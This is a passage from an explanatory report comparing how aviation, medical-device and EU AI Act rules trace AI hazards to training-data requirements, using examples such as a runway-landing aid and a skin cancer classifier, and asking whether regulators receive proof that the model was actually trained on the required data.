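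Suppose a landing aid uses a camera to find the runway, and the safety assessment shows that wet runways at dusk can mislead it. The applicant would turn this condition into a data quality requirement, check the dataset against it, and keep the checked version under configuration control. A manifest and a hash written by the training program would be suitable evidence of that control.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and was open for comment until 10 March 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal.

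A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's plan for the whole project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, has separate tasks for the general framework and for adapting the rules of each part of aviation. EASA's September list of recent deliverables does not include the second proposal, but it does include a draft of issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

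EASA also intended to draw on ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States. They were still working on it when issue 02 came out. An applicant who wants to rely on the standard should confirm with EASA which version is current and whether EASA accepts it as a way to meet the objectives.

The September paper suggests questions that authorities can ask and auditors can use, including how the applicant selected and labelled the datasets, how the evidence is linked to the safety assessment, and what audit access the authority needs. EASA also wants a "clear link" between AI assurance and the safety assessment, and controls on data collection, selection and labelling.

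The paper also proposes a rule for when AI tools need formal qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Under this rule, a model that automatically tags wet runways would need qualification if nobody checked its tags. It probably wouldn't be enough for people to accept or reject the tags it suggests, because nobody would be checking for wet runways it missed.

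### Medicine: a skin cancer classifier

A hazard can be concentrated in one group of patients. In a 2022 study, the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested AI classifiers on photographs of skin conditions confirmed by laboratory tests. One classifier, DeepDerm, recognised 69% of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 23% of the 48 on dark skin. The second figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 13% to 37%, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

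An overall score could easily hide this gap. If 5% of the cancers in a test set were on dark skin, DeepDerm's overall rate would be

0.95 × 69% + 0.05 × 23% ≈ 67%,

only 2 percentage points below its rate for light skin.

For the manufacturer of a skin cancer classifier, the hazard is a delayed diagnosis, and the obvious safety measure is to add training images of confirmed cancers on dark skin. The data requirement should count patients instead of photographs, since several photographs may show the same tumour. It should also require laboratory-confirmed labels, because if doctors miss cancers on dark skin and their opinions are used as labels, the classifier will learn to miss them too. Daneshjou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on varied images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, which is good evidence that such a measure can work.

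**Risk management.** The main standard is ISO 14971, which applies to all medical devices. It is voluntary, but manufacturers use it widely and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises it. It requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control measure is in place and, separately, that it is effective. The manufacturer must also keep a file that traces each hazard to these checks. If the extra images count as a risk control measure, the manufacturer needs both evidence that they were in the training data and a better test result for dark skin.

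AAMI, an American standards organisation for medical devices, has published AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It treats problems such as incomplete data and bias as possible causes of harm, so they belong in the risk file alongside hardware faults such as a faulty battery. Like ISO 14971, it lets the manufacturer decide how many images are enough.

**The FDA.** A manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission to sell a device like this in the United States. The FDA's guidance on AI consists of recommendations, but its decision on the device is binding. A draft from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected, labelled and divided their data, and how well the data represents the intended patients. It also recommends independent test data and separate results for relevant groups. For the skin classifier, the FDA's reviewers could therefore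 expect a separate result for patients with dark skin. However, the draft concentrates on descriptions and test results, and a manufacturer could probably follow it without logging the images used in each training run.

The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The procedure covers data management, retraining, performance tests and updates. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new submission for each change.

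A plan for the skin classifier could allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the new model finds at least 85% (an illustrative figure) of cancers on dark skin in independent test data and does no worse on light skin. The manufacturer has to commit to this pass limit before it has the new images, which is also useful for data measures.

In England, two clinical safety standards apply to health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, and a clinician trained in safety must approve them. The National Health Service has published guidance on supplementing these standards with AMLAS, whose data argument can connect a hazard log entry to data requirements and evidence. The guidance doesn't make AMLAS compulsory. The clinician normally works for the manufacturer or the hospital, so their approval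 is a less independent check than an FDA review.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal rule on training data, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, examine it for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. These requirements cover much of what a data measure needs, but they don't explicitly require developers to link each hazard to particular data.

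These duties don't apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in section A of the Act's first annex

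In the 2024 text, section A includes medical devices. Cars and aircraft are in section B, so Article 10 doesn't apply to them directly. The two sections are easy to confuse. *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force* (2026), from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives vehicle safety components as an example for the August 2028 date, but Cuatrecasas limits that date to section A.

The Act applies to cars and aircraft through other laws. Articles 102 to 109, as listed in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for these sectors. EASA issued NPA 2025-07 in response to the same requirements. A team building a stop-sign detector should therefore watch for changes to the type-approval rules instead of preparing for a deadline in 2028.

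For a skin classifier sold as a medical device, the assessor will often be a notified body, an organisation that an EU country authorises to check products. The 2024 text gives notified bodies access to the training, validation and test datasets where they need it. If other reasonable means of checking have failed, they can also request access to the trained model. The developer must retrain a system that fails the requirements on its training data before applying again. These powers would let an assessor recount the images of cancers on dark skin, but a recount doesn't show that the developer trained the model on them.

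Counting the patients from each group in a dataset may also require sensitive information about them. ERTICO explains that the amending law lets developers process such information, with safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Standards are supposed to make Article 10 more precise. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* calls for detailed technical specifications for Articles 9 to 15. The draft standard prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets. Once the Commission formally cites such a standard, a developer who follows it can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* describes a separate standard, EN 18286, which covers how a company manages quality throughout the life cycle. Following EN 18286 wouldn't establish whether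 a particular dataset is good enough.

### Comparing the texts

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Trace from hazard to data | Proof that the model used the data | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Yes, through AI safety requirements | Traceability is one of its dataset properties | Customer or independent assessor |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for fully automated vehicles | Safety concept must address hazards and scenarios | Could be part of the safety concept | National approval authority |
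| UN Regulation 185 | Not in force | Could be part of the safety case | Could be part of the safety case | Approval authority |
| EASA concept paper, issue 02 | Guidance, usable in certification projects | Yes, through the safety assessment and data quality requirements | Version control and traceability through the pipeline | EASA |
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary, widely used | Yes, if the data measure is a risk control measure | Manufacturer must verify that the measure is in place | FDA or notified body |
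| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Recommendations | Partly, through risk assessment and descriptions of the data | Mainly descriptions | FDA |
| AMLAS in the UK health service | Guidance | Yes, through safety requirements | No separate claim in the AMLAS data argument | Manufacturer and health organisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law, but not yet applicable | Partly, through checks for bias and gaps | Documents; access to data and sometimes the model | Notified body, for many medical devices |

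ISO 14971 comes closest to requiring both a trace from each hazard to its safety measure and proof that the measure is present. But it covers every kind of medical device and doesn't explain how to verify a measure that exists only in training data, so someone could verify it just by counting images in a folder. EASA's guidance helps more with verification because it also covers version control.

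### Documents or proof

One objection to these rules is that they mainly produce documents. A manufacturer that trained on the wrong version of its dataset could still submit an accurate report on the right one, and reviewers who read only the report would have no reason to object. The rules can also be as vague as the data requirements engineers try to avoid. For example, "sufficiently representative" appears in both Article 10 and the stop-sign requirement DR1, and neither has a pass criterion.

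Regulators have reasons for leaving so much open. EASA aims for "a flexible and solid foundation for future adaptation as technology evolves", as quoted by AIN. It also wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. Meeting reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) record a similar explanation in the UN forum. The co-chair of the group that drafted the automated driving rules said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

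This is sensible for thresholds. A stop-sign detector, a landing aid and a skin classifier need different data, and a legal minimum of 300 images could be excessive for one and far too low for another. Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to collect data for the test instead of for the hazard. But regulators differ in how much freedom they want to give manufacturers. According to the UNECE reports, China's national rules add more detailed provisions to the UN draft.

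Regulators have less reason to be flexible about proof of which data the developers used. A regulator could require this proof without choosing a threshold, a type of model or even a method. A team that trains its own model could produce a manifest, a hash and a data loader's log with little effort, and these would work equally well for images of road signs, runways and skin. Pretrained weights would need an exception or a separate explanation, because the manufacturer may have no records of the original data.

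Until a rule requires proof that the safety measures are in the data, the team can offer it voluntarily. EASA advises authorities to ask applicants about their data sources and validation evidence before discussing detailed approval routes, and the FDA meets manufacturers before they apply. At that stage, the team can show the authority one complete trace, from a hazard to the model file, and ask whether it would accept the same evidence for the other hazards. If the authority wants something else, such as a log of every training batch, the team can still arrange to record it before training starts.
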